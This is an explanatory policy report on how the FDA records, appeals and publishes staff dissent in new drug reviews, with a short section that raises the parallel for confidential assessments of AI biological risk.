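# Publication of FDA Review Memos and Internal Dissent, and Its Lessons for AI Biological Risk Assessment

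## FDA drug review and the people who write the memos

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a new drug in the United States. Staff scientists study each application and write memos with their analysis and recommendations. After the FDA approves a new drug, it posts these memos online, including those by staff who argued against approval, but removes trade secrets and other protected details. Outsiders can often see where the agency's experts disagreed and why their superiors approved the drug anyway.

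### What the FDA decides

A company that applies to market a drug, called the sponsor, submits full reports of its studies, along with the drug's composition, manufacturing methods and proposed label. Under the U.S. Code's *New drugs* section, the FDA must refuse the application if the tests do not show that the drug is safe for the proposed use, if the manufacturing methods are inadequate to preserve the drug's quality, or if there is no "substantial evidence" that it works. Substantial evidence means adequate and well-controlled studies from which qualified experts "could fairly and responsibly" conclude that the drug has the claimed effect. One such study can be enough if the agency judges that other evidence confirms it.

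These definitions leave a lot to judgment. Competent statisticians can disagree about whether a trial was well controlled, and physicians who agree on a drug's side effects can disagree about whether the benefit is worth them.

Approval also requires the FDA and the sponsor to agree on the text of the label, which states who the drug is for and carries the warnings. The agency can impose postmarketing requirements, which are further studies done once the drug is on sale. For drugs with exceptional risks, it can require a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy, which may include guides for patients or clinicians, or restrictions on distribution (Congressional Research Service, *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness*, 2018).

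According to *FDA Action on Applications and Abbreviated Applications*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), the FDA has 180 days to send the sponsor either an approval letter or a complete response letter, unless the two sides agree on a longer period. In a complete response letter, the FDA explains why it cannot approve the application in its present form.

### Evidence that outsiders cannot see

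Most of the evidence behind the decision is the sponsor's confidential property. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) bars the FDA from disclosing even that an application exists before the agency sends an approval letter, unless someone has already made that fact public. The same rule appears in *Toward Greater Transparency at FDA* (2025), a list of proposed reforms from the consumer advocacy group Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI).

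The existence of an application is rarely secret. CSPI cites a study which found that sponsors had disclosed 97.6% of applications in 2016, mostly in press releases and securities filings and mostly within a week of applying. But CSPI is still asking the FDA to release clinical study reports, which are sponsors' full accounts of their trials, even for drugs already on the market. Freedom of information law exempts material that a company keeps confidential and that the agency has assured the company it will protect. The Justice Department advises that agencies give this assurance by default, unless they say at the time of submission that they intend to disclose the material. The FDA doesn't say this, although it could for anything except trade secrets.

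So an outside scientist who doubts a drug usually cannot rerun the sponsor's analysis from the full file, but after approval can read a memo by someone at the FDA who had access to that file.

### From the reviewers to the center director

The FDA calls a drug whose active ingredient it has never approved before a "new molecular entity." Most applications for these drugs go to its Center for Drug Evaluation and Research, while a second center handles vaccines, blood products and other biological therapies. The drug center's manual chapter on applications, *NDAs/BLAs/Efficacy Supplements* (2016), specifies what each person in the review chain must write.

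The primary reviewers are at the bottom of the hierarchy. They specialize in medicine, statistics, clinical pharmacology (how the body handles the drug, and at what dose), animal toxicology, or manufacturing quality. Each writes a discipline review, a memo with that specialty's own analysis and recommendation. Reviewers check the sponsor's calculations and also reanalyze the data. *Reviews Complete and Acceptable?*, an archived guide to the process, gives the example of a reviewer who disagrees with the sponsor about which trial patients belong in the analysis and retests the claim on a different selection. If a medical reviewer's reanalysis differs from the sponsor's, the reviewer will probably ask the statistician to look at it again.

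Each discipline has a team leader, who signs off on the primary review. A team leader who disagrees with it writes a secondary review, which must address the differences and give reasons. Once a scientific review is final, the U.S. Code forbids both managers and the reviewer from changing it, so the team leader cannot edit the primary review instead.

The cross-discipline team leader then files a review of the whole application. If this person also leads one of the disciplines, a single memo covers both roles.

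The director of the review division then discusses the decision or recommendation with the cross-discipline team leader and the reviewers, and writes a memo. This memo is normally the summary review, which brings together the disciplines' conclusions. In it, the director must note critical issues and disagreements, describe how the staff resolved them, and explain any nonconcurrence (a formal refusal to agree with someone else's review or conclusion).

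Each office director oversees the divisions in a broad field such as neuroscience or cancer. When the decision is the office director's to make, he or she writes another memo recording it and explaining why he or she agrees or disagrees with the review team and the division director. Sometimes the division director wants to send a complete response letter but the office director decides to approve the drug. The FDA manual then treats both memos as summary reviews, so the division director's argument stays on record alongside the office director's.

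Who signs the decision on a new drug application depends on how new the drug is. The FDA commissioner holds the legal power and delegates it in writing. The current delegation, the FDA's *New Drug Applications, Abbreviated New Drug Applications, and their Supplements* (2026), has been in force since 30 March 2026. For a new molecular entity, an office-level director or deputy, or someone higher, must sign. Division directors and their deputies can sign for other new drug applications.

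The center director runs the drug center and has nothing to write in an ordinary case. The manual only suggests that the project manager include the director on the email announcing the approval. But the director has full authority to approve drugs and can overrule everyone below. Under the FDA's *Equal Voice* (2025), the drug center's policy on differences of opinion, staff can appeal a pending decision up the management chain as far as the center director, and whoever decides the appeal should then sign the decision that was appealed.

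### What is in an approval package

The approval package is the set of FDA documents behind an approval (the agency's own term is "action package"). Federal law requires the FDA to publish it, within 30 days for a drug with a new active ingredient. It appears on Drugs@FDA, a public database which, according to the FDA, covers most drug products approved since 1939 and has reviews for the majority of those approved since 1998. A traditional package looks roughly like this:

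| Document | Who writes it | What a reader finds |
|---|---|---|
| Approval letter | Project manager drafts; the authorized official signs | The decision and its conditions |
| Label | Sponsor and FDA agree on the text | Approved use, patients, dose, warnings |
| Summary review | Usually the division director | Every discipline's conclusions, the disagreements and how they ended |
| Office director memo | Office director | The final decision, with reasons for siding with or against the team |
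| Cross-discipline team leader review | Cross-discipline team leader | One assessment across all the specialties |
| Medical review | Physician | Benefits and harms in the trials |
| Statistical review | Statistician | Reanalysis of the trial results |
| Clinical pharmacology review | Clinical pharmacologist | Dosing and how the body handles the drug |
| Nonclinical review | Pharmacologist or toxicologist | Animal studies, including cancer risk |
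| Chemistry or quality review | Chemists and manufacturing specialists | Composition, production and factories |
| Other reviews | Specialists in risk management, children's medicine, trial inspections | Narrower questions, where they arise |
| Officer/employee list | Project manager | Names of staff who took part in the approval |

Staff appear on the last item, the list of officers and employees, only if they consent. The FDA's *Officer/Employee List* for application 761278, for example, gives names in alphabetical order, without titles or any indication of what each person thought.

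Packages from the biologics center differ a little. The FDA's examples of their contents include a "summary basis" for the regulatory action and summary minutes of meetings with the applicant, alongside the discipline memos.

Even a full package omits some records. The FDA's *Action Packages for NDAs and Efficacy Supplements* (2002), the earlier edition of the manual chapter, says that a package "is not a complete administrative record" and cites factory inspection reports as an example of what is left out. The published package now leaves out more. According to *US FDA's Streamlined Drug Approval Packages Shine Less Light On Sponsor Interactions*, an article in the Pink Sheet, a pharmaceutical trade publication, the drug center no longer routinely posts minutes of mid-cycle and late-cycle meetings with sponsors, or some of the correspondence. Public Citizen, another advocacy group, recounts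 that the FDA has been moving from separate discipline reviews to a joint document since 2019, so the package described here is the traditional one.

### What the staff disagree about

The best count of internal disagreements comes from *Disagreements Within the US Food and Drug Administration*, by MacGregor, Zhang and colleagues (2020), who reviewed all 174 approval packages for novel drugs that the FDA approved from 2011 to 2015. They began with the summary review, office director memo, cross-discipline review and medical review, where staff tend to describe disagreements, then searched the rest of each package by keyword. They found at least one disagreement in 42 packages (24%).

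In 12 packages (7%), staff disagreed about whether to approve the drug at all. These drugs included ticagrelor, which prevents blood clots, and flibanserin, which treats low sexual desire in women. In 10 packages (6%), staff disagreed about which patients should get the drug, as with the diabetes drug canagliflozin. Disputes over the conditions of approval were much more common, occurring in 35 packages (20%). Of these, 20 concerned safety warnings, studies required after approval, or risk plans, and the other 15 concerned matters such as the phrasing of the label. Some packages contained more than one kind of dispute.

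Disagreements over which patients a drug should be approved for can be as fundamental as disagreements over whether to approve it at all. The Pink Sheet's *Drug Review Profiles* describes an internal dispute over Ocrevus, Genentech's drug for multiple sclerosis. Genentech had strong evidence in the relapsing form of the disease and a weak study in the primary progressive form, and FDA staff argued over whether the relapsing evidence could confirm the progressive result. Approval for patients with the progressive form depended on the answer.

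Most disagreements were between specialties or between levels of the hierarchy. MacGregor and colleagues counted 155 instances, and only 18 were between reviewers in the same discipline. In disputes over approval itself, the objections came mainly from lower-ranking staff. Medical reviewers opposed approval in five of their six disputes and statisticians in three of their four, while division directors did so in one of nine and office directors in none of five. However, the sample includes only approved drugs, and when an office director opposes a drug, the FDA usually issues a complete response letter instead of approving it. The figures therefore don't show that senior officials are more lenient.

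The FDA attached a postmarketing requirement or a risk plan to 11 of the 12 drugs whose approval was in dispute. The objections may have led to those conditions, but it is hard to tell because MacGregor and colleagues give no figure for undisputed drugs. Their count of disputed approvals is probably too low, since it includes only disagreements that someone wrote down.

Dissent can also come from someone without an assigned role. A reviewer filed an unsolicited review of the heart drug sacubitril-valsartan (Entresto), and members of the regular disciplines disagreed with its conclusions.

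### Sponsors and advisory committees

A staff memo can sharply criticize an application without containing any internal dissent, because the whole team may agree that the sponsor has counted the wrong patients or overstated a benefit. Summary reviews have to cover disputes with the sponsor as well as disputes within the team, so a reader looking for internal dissent has to distinguish the two. The Ocrevus file involved both. Besides the argument over patients, FDA quality reviewers objected to Genentech's manufacturing process, and the company won approval by adding tests and committing to fix problems with process control.

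Advisory committees are another, much more visible source of disagreement. They are panels of outside experts whom the FDA can consult before it decides. The U.S. Code requires them to include a consumer representative, a drug industry representative, and at least two members with expertise in the disease concerned. Full-time FDA staff cannot vote. Meetings are normally open to the public and sometimes reveal trial results that would otherwise have stayed confidential.

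The committees' votes do not bind the FDA, but its decisions usually agree with them. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, studied 409 meetings from 2010 to 2021 and found that the agency's action matched 262 of 298 votes, or 88%. The committees might be persuading the FDA, but they might equally be predicting its decision, or the agency might organize the meetings to favor the answer it wants.

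When the FDA and its advisory committees disagree on a new drug, the FDA is usually the more permissive. By November 2022, it had approved 20 of the 60 drugs that a committee had voted against and turned down 5 of the 147 that a committee had supported. In some of those 20 cases, the FDA had evidence that the committee did not have when it voted. Among drugs that reached the market, the median wait was 74 days after a favorable vote and 700 days after an unfavorable one, which was long enough for new data to arrive. The FDA seldom called the committee back to review the new data.

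The FDA has also been consulting its advisory committees less often. Daval and colleagues counted 50 meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021. In any case, a committee vote is poor evidence of what the staff thought. The FDA can approve a drug against its advisers' wishes with every reviewer in favor, or follow a unanimous committee over the written objections of its own statistician, and only the memos show which happened.

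### Confidential assessments of AI

An AI-bio assessment is an evaluation of whether an AI system could help someone cause serious biological harm, for example by making a pathogen more dangerous, and whether the system's safeguards are sufficient. Like drug reviewers, assessors have to make judgment calls on incomplete evidence and can be expected to disagree. Much of their evidence is also confidential, partly for commercial reasons, as with drugs, and partly because of information hazards, which are risks that arise from true information becoming known. For example, a detailed account of what a system can do might help an attacker. The question is whether recording assessors' dissent and releasing it later would improve outside scrutiny of these assessments and make the people who act on them more accountable.

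## How disagreement is recorded and settled inside the FDA

A reviewer who opposes a drug can put a signed memo in the official file, where no one may alter it, and can appeal the decision as far as the commissioner. But the reviewer cannot stop the approval. A federal regulation governs the file, and each center has its own procedure for appeals.

### The memo in the file

Suppose an FDA statistician concludes that a trial failed, but the division director wants to approve the drug. The statistician recommends against approval in the discipline review, and the team leader disagrees in a secondary review. Under the FDA's manual chapter on applications, the head of the statistics division may then add a brief review to resolve the conflict.

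These documents go into the administrative file, the FDA's official record of how it reached a decision. A federal regulation, 21 CFR 10.70, sets the rules for the file (FindLaw reproduces the text as of January 2025). For every significant decision, staff must file their evaluations, meeting minutes, and the recommendations of individual employees, including supervisors. The recommendations must show "significant controversies or differences of opinion and their resolution."

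The regulation also lets any FDA employee who is working or has worked on a matter record their views in a memo and have it placed in the file, even if nobody asked for it. The regulation doesn't require a supervisor's consent. The author must sign and date the memo, stick to the issues, and leave out "intemperate remarks" and personnel complaints. After that, no one may alter or remove it, and the author must put any revisions in a new document. A memo that isn't in the file has "no status or effect."

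Section 10.70 sets no deadlines, doesn't mention retaliation, and doesn't entitle the statistician to a ruling on the disagreement. To get a ruling, the statistician has to use the drug center's Equal Voice policy.

### Equal Voice and "alignment"

The name comes from a plan to give drug safety staff an "equal voice" in decisions. The drug center considered the plan at an internal workshop, described in the Pink Sheet's *Drug Safety's "Equal Voice" To Be Considered At Internal CDER Workshop*. *Integrated Drug Reviews at the US Food and Drug Administration* (Herder, Morten and Doshi, 2020) dates the initiative to 2008. The center issued the written policy in September 2010, rewrote it in April 2022, adding two older dispute procedures, and revised it again on 12 August 2025. The policy now covers all of the center's staff.

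The Pink Sheet's *CDER “Equal Voice” Policy Does Not Mean Equal Weight In Decision-Making* reported that each discipline gets equal time but not equal weight. Under the current policy, the decision-maker must consider every relevant discipline but may decide that some matter more to the question, so a division director can hear out the statistician and then side with the physicians.

The goal of these discussions is what the FDA calls alignment, meaning general support for a decision. Staff are aligned if they are willing to support the decision because the decision-maker has weighed all the views and options, even if they recommended something else. So the statistician can align with the approval and still leave a negative review in the file, and an outsider who learns that a team was "aligned" knows very little about what its members thought of the drug.

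A decision-maker who rejects a discipline's view must explain why and give that discipline enough notice to take the matter higher. The center strongly encourages staff to settle disagreements informally first, for example by talking one-on-one or consulting another expert. If that fails, they can involve the next level of managers, still informally.

Under the FDA's Equal Voice policy, staff should put their views and evidence in the file whether or not anyone disagreed, and the decision-maker's memo should cover any differences of opinion. Herder and colleagues say the policy also requires the FDA to publish dissents and the reasons for overruling them. The current policy requires neither, so publication depends on other rules.

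### Formal appeals in the drug center

Any member of the drug center's staff can start a formal appeal by writing a dispute statement that explains what they disagree with, what should change, and why. The statement goes into the file and to the manager one level above the decision-maker. That manager rules on the dispute in a memo, which also goes into the file. A staff member who still disagrees can repeat the process at each level up to the center director.

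The FDA uses Procedure A for disputes within one management chain and Procedure B for disputes across chains, such as one between a statistician and a medical division. Under Procedure B, the manager who decides should consult counterparts at the same level in the other chains. Neither procedure has fixed deadlines.

Appeals cannot rest on new information, and the center counts a new analysis of old data as new information. If the statistician reanalyzes the trial data to strengthen the case, the result has to go back to the person whose decision is being appealed. This is fair to that person, who might change their mind, but it takes time when the approval deadline may be close.

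Procedure C is for urgent cases with serious consequences for public health, and goes straight to the center director. The staff member submits the case to the center's ombuds, an official who helps to resolve disputes, and explains why the ordinary routes would be too slow. The ombuds consults the center director and has five business days to accept or refuse the case. If the ombuds accepts it, an ad hoc panel has 35 business days to make a recommendation, and the center director then has five more to decide. The panel includes someone from a list of FDA staff that the staff member can propose. With time to appoint the panel, the process takes about 50 business days, or ten weeks.

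However, staff can't use Procedure C if the center director has already decided the matter, so it isn't open to reviewers the director has overruled.

The policy describes the center as "absolutely committed" to protecting staff from retaliation for differing professional opinions, and makes everyone in the management chain responsible for that protection. It sets no penalty for a manager who retaliates.

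### Appeals in the biologics center

The biologics center has stricter deadlines. Anyone directly involved in a disagreement can use its procedure, the FDA's *Resolution of Differences in Scientific Judgement in the Review Process* (2009). The employee notifies the center's ombudsman and gives the supervisor a standard form listing all the points in dispute. The supervisor has 21 days to answer each point in writing, and the employee has a week after that to appeal to the next level. If the dispute reaches the center director, the ombudsman has 14 days to check the paperwork before the director's 30 days begin.

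A reviewer who appeals through a branch chief, a division director and an office director could wait 128 days for the center director's ruling, while the FDA nominally has 180 days to review the entire application. A faster route requires "clear and persuasive evidence" of a serious and imminent risk to public health. The forms and the supervisors' answers go into the product's file and a separate dispute file. The policy promises deliberation "without retaliation" but gives no details.

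The FDA's device center has similar procedures, and *Cross-Center Dispute Resolution at the FDA* (FDA, 2014) covers disagreements between centers.

### Appeal to the commissioner

An employee who loses before the center director can appeal once more, through an agency-wide process. *Scientific Dispute Resolution at FDA* (FDA, 2009; last changed in 2021) describes this process and sets minimum requirements for each center's own procedure. An individual, a group or a whole office can file within 10 days of receiving the center's written decision. A board of mostly ombudsmen, chaired by the FDA's chief scientist, should finish its review by day 60, and the commissioner decides by day 90. Board members from the center concerned recuse themselves.

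In this appeal, the board examines whether the center followed its own procedures, considered all the relevant evidence, and let the employee raise concerns at every level. If the center did all of this, its decision stands; otherwise, the commissioner can send the case back for another look. According to one sentence in the guide, the commissioner makes a final decision "about the issue under dispute," but the detailed steps don't include deciding whether the drug works. A dispute over the muscular dystrophy drug eteplirsen reached this stage in 2016.

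The FDA normally acts on a drug without waiting for a dispute about it to be settled. Only the center director can delay the decision, and only if the appeal raises substantial questions about a significant risk to public health and the delay would not itself harm public health. It is hard to argue that a delay would do no harm when the drug might treat a fatal disease.

The guide also recommends practices such as consulting outside experts, but centers can ignore them. The Federation of American Scientists' *FDA Staff and Leadership Disagreements and the Role of the AdComm*, which draws on interviews with 30 current and former advisory committee members, proposes making these practices mandatory and bringing in neutral parties, possibly from outside government. Bringing in neutral parties seems reasonable, since the board's standing members all work for the agency whose conduct they are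 reviewing.

The main routes compare as follows:

| Route | Who can use it | Who decides | Time limits | Protection from retaliation | What staff put in writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memo under 10.70 | Employees who work or have worked on the matter | No ruling | None | None in this regulation | Signed memo in the file |
| Drug center, Procedures A and B | Any drug center employee | Next manager up, then each level to the center director | None fixed | Yes | Dispute statement and each manager's memo, in the file |
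| Drug center, Procedure C | Any drug center employee with an urgent, serious case | Center director, after a panel's advice | About 50 business days | Yes | All appeal records, in the file |
| Biologics center | Anyone directly involved | Each supervisor up to the center director | 21 days per supervisor; 30 for the center director | Yes | Forms and answers, in the product and dispute files |
| Agency-wide appeal | A person, group or office with a center director's written decision | Commissioner, after the board's advice | 10 days to file; 90 to decide | Yes | Written appeal, board's findings, commissioner's decision |

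### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The only reason the FDA gives for revising Equal Voice in August 2025 is to comply with Executive Order 14151, President Trump's order ending federal diversity programs. The appeal procedures are still in place.

Three days later the agency issued *Gold Standard Science at FDA* to carry out another of Trump's executive orders. The FDA (2025) keeps the existing dispute procedures and restates what 10.70 requires. It also affirms that federal employees have a right to be free from retaliation for "voicing scientific dissent," and tells staff they can report retaliation outside the FDA, to the health department's inspector general or to the US Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency that protects whistleblowers.

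The new guide lets employees report, anonymously if they wish, concerns about scientific standards that no existing procedure covers. If informal efforts to resolve a concern fail, a panel of three FDA staff members makes a recommendation and the commissioner decides. A dispute about how to interpret a drug trial would normally still go through the older appeals. Staff don't need their supervisors' approval to publish articles that disagree with the agency, but they must present the views as their own and obey applicable laws, including limits on disclosing companies' confidential information.

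The main change in 2026 has been who hears the final appeal. Marty Makary resigned as commissioner in May, and his acting successor, Kyle Diamantas, resigned effective 4 December (Bascom and Cooper, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*, 2026). Robert F. Kennedy Jr. then named Sara Brenner acting commissioner, two weeks after Trump withdrew his nominee for the permanent job (PBS News, *RFK Jr. names ally and MAHA supporter Dr. Sara Brenner*, 2026). The process is 90 days long, so an employee who appealed in October could easily get a decision from someone who wasn't in charge when the appeal began.

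### What reviewers can and cannot insist on

Reviewers' right to be heard comes mostly from the centers' policies. The commissioner can enforce it by sending a case back, but a manager who listens and considers the evidence has satisfied it, even if the decision goes against the reviewer.

Their right to have a dissent kept is stronger. It comes from a federal regulation, and the signed memo stays in the file even if every manager up to the commissioner thinks the statistician is wrong.

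Reviewers cannot block a decision. With rare exceptions, the drug center must finalize all its reviews before it acts, but a negative review meets this requirement as well as a favorable one. Even if a reviewer persuades the division director, an office director can still reverse the division director's decision, because 21 CFR 10.75 lets supervisors review a subordinate's decision on their own initiative. Denying reviewers a veto is probably sensible, since one person in any specialty could otherwise keep a drug off the market, but it means that a dissent often matters only if someone reads it later.

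### How dissent goes unrecorded

The FDA's protections for dissent mostly apply to signed documents, but much disagreement happens before anything is signed. If the statistician objects in a meeting and then lets the matter drop, the objection may be recorded only in the minutes, if someone took minutes and included it. The drug center's preference for informal settlement makes this more likely, because only a formal appeal requires a dispute statement. The biologics center tells staff to document informal discussions and their outcome too, which should help if staff do it.

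The record can also miss disagreements that are settled in drafts. The ban in 10.70 on altering documents begins once the author has finished, dated and signed them, and the drug center treats a review as final only when it is in the archive with all the required signatures. Until then, a reviewer can soften a conclusion after talking to the team leader. Often this is how review should work, because a colleague has caught a mistake. But if the FDA keeps only the final version, an outside reader can't distinguish a corrected error from a suppressed objection. Herder and colleagues worry that disagreements could also shrink or disappear when several disciplines write a single review together.

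Managers can also move a reviewer to another application. The reviewer can still read the file and add a memo to it, but only to the extent that this doesn't interfere with new assignments. If the reviewer is moved before finishing the discipline review, the replacement writes it and may reach a different conclusion. A reviewer who leaves the FDA loses the right to add a memo, because 10.70 gives that right only to employees.

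Pressure to agree is harder to detect. Equal Voice forbids pressuring staff to change their views and acknowledges that staff may be reluctant to contradict their leaders. But discipline representatives must also work with their managers to make sure the views they present are consistent with the discipline's policies. A statistician who disagrees with the rest of the statistics office might therefore never get to raise the objection with the division director, except by writing it down or appealing within that office.

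A reviewer who gives in to pressure will also struggle to record that in the drug's file, because memos in the file are not allowed to contain personnel complaints or undocumented charges. The reviewer could complain to an ombudsman or the inspector general instead, but someone who later reads the file would probably see only a favorable review.

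## The law and the steps that put review memos online

Most federal agencies can keep internal review memos secret, including dissents. For new drugs, section 916 of the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 requires the FDA to publish them.

### What the FDA could otherwise withhold

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which Congress passed in 1966, lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records. Agencies can withhold material that falls under one of nine exemptions. *More on the Impact of the FDA RIFs* (Wicks and Walsh, 2025) lists the ones the FDA uses most, including Exemption 4 (trade secrets and confidential commercial information), Exemption 5 (memos within and between agencies), and Exemption 6 (personal privacy).

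Courts have long read Exemption 5 to cover deliberative documents, in which officials give advice or opinions before a decision. The idea is that staff will be franker with their superiors if they don't expect their words to be published. A statistician's memo arguing against approval fits this description. Under the general rules, the FDA could withhold it for 25 years, after which the protection for deliberations lapses.

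Exemption 5 is optional, so an agency can choose to release its own deliberations. Exemption 4 is different in practice because it covers companies' secrets, and a federal official who discloses them without legal authority commits a crime.

The FDA released some of its reasoning long before 2007. Its regulations provided for a "summary basis of approval" for drugs approved since July 1975, although the drug's manufacturer could write the first draft. In 1977, according to CSPI, a government review panel complained that the FDA kept too much secret and urged Congress to put scientific data about new drugs in the public domain. A bill that included many of the panel's ideas failed the next year. By the late 1990s the agency was putting many of the reviews themselves online, but it did so by choice and could have left out an awkward memo.

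Congress made publication mandatory after the controversy over the painkiller Vioxx. Merck withdrew the popular drug in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes, and an FDA safety scientist told the Senate that his superiors had pressed him to soften his conclusions about it.

### Section 916, clause by clause

Section 916 is now 21 U.S.C. 355(l)(2), which has five subparagraphs, A to E. The current text is on govinfo, the federal government's online archive of its publications.

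Subparagraph A requires the FDA to publish the approval package for new drugs and biological products on its website. It doesn't cover generics, which companies submit under a different subsection. The deadline is 30 days after approval if the FDA had not previously approved the drug's active moiety, roughly the part of the molecule responsible for the drug's effect. For biological products, the same deadline applies if the FDA had not previously approved the active ingredient.

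For any other drug, such as a new combination of two old ones, the FDA has to post the package only after three FOIA requests for it, and "not later than 30 days after the third request." The first two people to ask can still get copies through the ordinary FOIA queue. The law doesn't require the requests to come from different people, so one researcher could perhaps file all three.

Subparagraph B sets a much shorter deadline for the summary review, which the FDA must publish within 48 hours of approval, "except where such materials require redaction." That exception probably covers many summaries, since a summary deals with every discipline, including manufacturing. B sets no other deadline for a summary that needs redaction, so the FDA can presumably wait and publish it with the rest of the package.

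Subparagraph C lists what the package must contain. The broadest item is "Documents generated by the Food and Drug Administration related to review of the application." The law never mentions the discipline reviews by name, so they fall under this item. That omission became important when the FDA started merging the reviews into one document. The package must also include the labeling the sponsor submitted and documents from the drug's development about the application's format and content.

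Subparagraph (C) also requires the summary review to cover disagreements "with the applicant and within the review team" and to explain "any nonconcurrence with review conclusions." The FDA therefore has to publish an account of each dispute as well as the memos of the people involved. The division director usually writes the summary and is sometimes a party to the dispute, so the account may not be neutral, but readers can check it against the discipline reviews.

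The law also requires memos from the division director and office director. If they agree with the summary, "a brief statement of concurrence" is enough; otherwise, they must write a separate review or an addendum.

The last item in C is the list of officers and employees. Reviewers can keep their names off this list, but rarely off their own memos. *SOPP 8401.7* (2022), the FDA biologics center's procedure for posting packages, gives staff seven business days to answer a request for consent, which they must give in writing. But the center removes an employee's name from a memo only in unusual circumstances, such as danger to the employee's life or physical safety, so anyone who opposes a drug in writing should expect the sponsor to learn their name.

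Subparagraph D treats a scientific review as the reviewer's own work and bans changes to it "once final." The regulation on the administrative file already protected signed memos, but the FDA can amend its regulations without Congress, which it cannot do with a statute. Neither the regulation nor subparagraph D protects drafts.

Under subparagraph E, section 916 "does not authorize the disclosure of any trade secret," confidential commercial or financial information, or any other information exempt under FOIA. That includes deliberative material covered by Exemption 5. Read literally, E could negate much of what C requires, because the FDA could call the statistician's objection deliberative and redact it.

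In practice the FDA publishes a lot of internal argument, and MacGregor and colleagues found disagreements in 42 packages. A broad reading of E would also be hard to defend, because C requires an account of disagreements within the review team, and such an account is deliberative almost by definition. The FDA also doesn't need section 916 to release its own deliberations, since it already had that power. Still, it could try to rely on E to withhold a particular memo.

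Section 916 contains no penalty for missing a deadline.

### From approval to the website

At the biologics center, preparation starts about four weeks before the expected approval, when the project manager asks the communications office for a contact. Reviewers upload a signed, locked copy and an editable copy of each memo, and tick a box marked "Post to Web." They must also add text descriptions of images and complex tables, because federal law requires agency websites to be accessible to people with disabilities. The project manager and the chair of the review committee check that the right documents are marked, and the office director signs a memo forwarding the package.

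On the day of approval, the project manager emails the approval letter, the label and the summary to the communications office to help it meet the 48-hour deadline. Disclosure staff there download everything marked for the web and redact any exempt material. A separate team then posts the documents, and the project manager checks that they are correct.

The disclosure staff download the files only once, immediately after they receive the approval email. If nobody has marked a memo by then, it won't appear online unless someone sends it separately. Members of the review committee mark their own memos, which gives dissenters some protection. An employee outside the committee who filed an unsolicited memo would probably have to rely on the project manager to mark it.

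The center can also replace a memo it has already posted. The new version must have a statement at the top explaining the changes and the reason for them. But if the correction arrives before posting, the explanation goes to the disclosure staff by email and the public never sees the earlier version. It isn't obvious how this fits with the ban on altering final reviews, since the procedure doesn't limit replacements to fixes that seem harmless, such as correcting a typing error.

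The drug center works similarly. Its project managers compile the package, and after approval its disclosure staff redact packages in order of priority. According to the 2016 FDA manual chapter, the package must include the reviews from every round of an application. If the FDA turned a drug down at first and approved it two years later, the package should therefore contain the original objections.

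### What the redactions remove

How much of a dissent the FDA redacts depends on the dissent's subject. FDA Law Blog's *Radical Transparency, Act II* describes a batch of complete response letters that the FDA released in September 2025. The agency left most of the clinical and statistical criticism visible and blacked out most of the criticism of product quality. It typically redacts the letters in approval packages the same way, because manufacturing details are more likely to be confidential commercial information.

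Review memos probably show the same pattern, since the same exemption applies to them. Outsiders can usually follow an argument about whether a trial succeeded but may learn very little about a chemist's objection to the sponsor's factory.

Redactors also have a reason to remove too much. They could harm a company and face personal consequences if they leave in a trade secret, but they will probably never hear about a harmless sentence they black out.

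### Does the FDA meet its deadlines?

The evidence on this is mostly anecdotal, and much of it concerns drugs for which the automatic 30-day deadline doesn't apply.

In 2012 Public Citizen complained to the head of the FDA's drug center. Its *Letter to FDA Addressing Recent Failures to Disclose New Drug Application Approval* lists five packages that the group had to request under FOIA. The FDA had posted the package for Bydureon, a diabetes drug, five months after approval and the one for Juvisync, a combination pill, after nine months. It expected to post the one for Intermezzo, a sleeping pill, 13 months after approval. The other two were still missing after seven and nine months.

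All five drugs seem to have contained active ingredients that the FDA had approved before, so the 30-day deadline would have started only with a third request, and the FDA may not have broken section 916. But the letter shows how long people can wait when the automatic deadline doesn't apply. Public Citizen, which used the packages to advise patients, asked the FDA to release all of them within three months and noted that the agency used to post them within a few months without being asked.

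In 2018, the drug center stopped posting some meeting minutes and correspondence. According to the Pink Sheet, it wanted to release the most scientifically meaningful documents sooner. This seems a reasonable trade if the reviews do come out faster, though outsiders lose some of the record of what the sponsor and the FDA told each other.

The staff cuts of spring 2025 made delays worse. The health department dismissed many of the people who process FDA records, including staff who posted approval packages. On 10 April, Wicks and Walsh reported, without giving figures, that packages were taking longer to appear on Drugs@FDA and that some routine postings were late or not appearing at all. The remaining FOIA staff had told them it could take at least a month just to provide new estimates of when requesters would get their documents.

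The FDA soon reversed some of the cuts. *In reversal, FDA rehires staff tasked with releasing public records* (Pradhan, 2025) reported that some records staff received notices on 1 May that they would keep their jobs, but the staff it described handled medical devices and tobacco. In July, *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy* (FDA Law Blog, 2025) still described a backlog and called approval packages "often slow to appear" despite the law.

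Packages also compete with other work for the same kind of staff. According to CSPI, the FDA received nearly 12,000 FOIA requests in fiscal year 2024 and ended the year with 3,967 requests and appeals outstanding, almost double the number in 2017. Court orders can take up much of the remaining capacity. *RFK Jr.'s Purge of FOIA Staff at FDA*, from KFF Health News, cites a worker who said the vaccine division's staff on FOIA lawsuits were working almost exclusively on cases about COVID-19 vaccine records. In one of those cases, the government had already handed over about 4.5 million pages and had at least 1.2 million more to process.

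### Companies ask for faster publication

Drug companies, whose secrets the redactions protect, have recently pressed the FDA to publish more. Their fees fund much of the agency's drug review, and every five years the FDA negotiates with their trade groups over what it will do in return. In the latest talks, the industry proposed that the FDA post redacted packages within 30 days of approval for all new drugs and biologics, and for efficacy supplements, which are mostly applications to approve new uses of existing drugs. The proposal was part of a plan to help more applications succeed the first time, so companies presumably want to learn from the FDA's reviews of their competitors' applications.

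The law already sets a 30-day deadline for drugs with new active ingredients. The companies asked for it anyway, which suggests they didn't trust the FDA to meet it.

The FDA (2026) replied on 13 January that 30 days was "not feasible" for efficacy supplements. It approves well over 200 a year, and its redactors also work on FOIA requests and litigation. A new redactor would need about two years of training. When the industry asked about AI, the FDA said it was piloting the technology on low-risk documents such as short reports, but not on approval packages for new drugs or supplements. Those packages run to hundreds of pages, and a mistake could release a company's secrets and have consequences for individual FDA staff.

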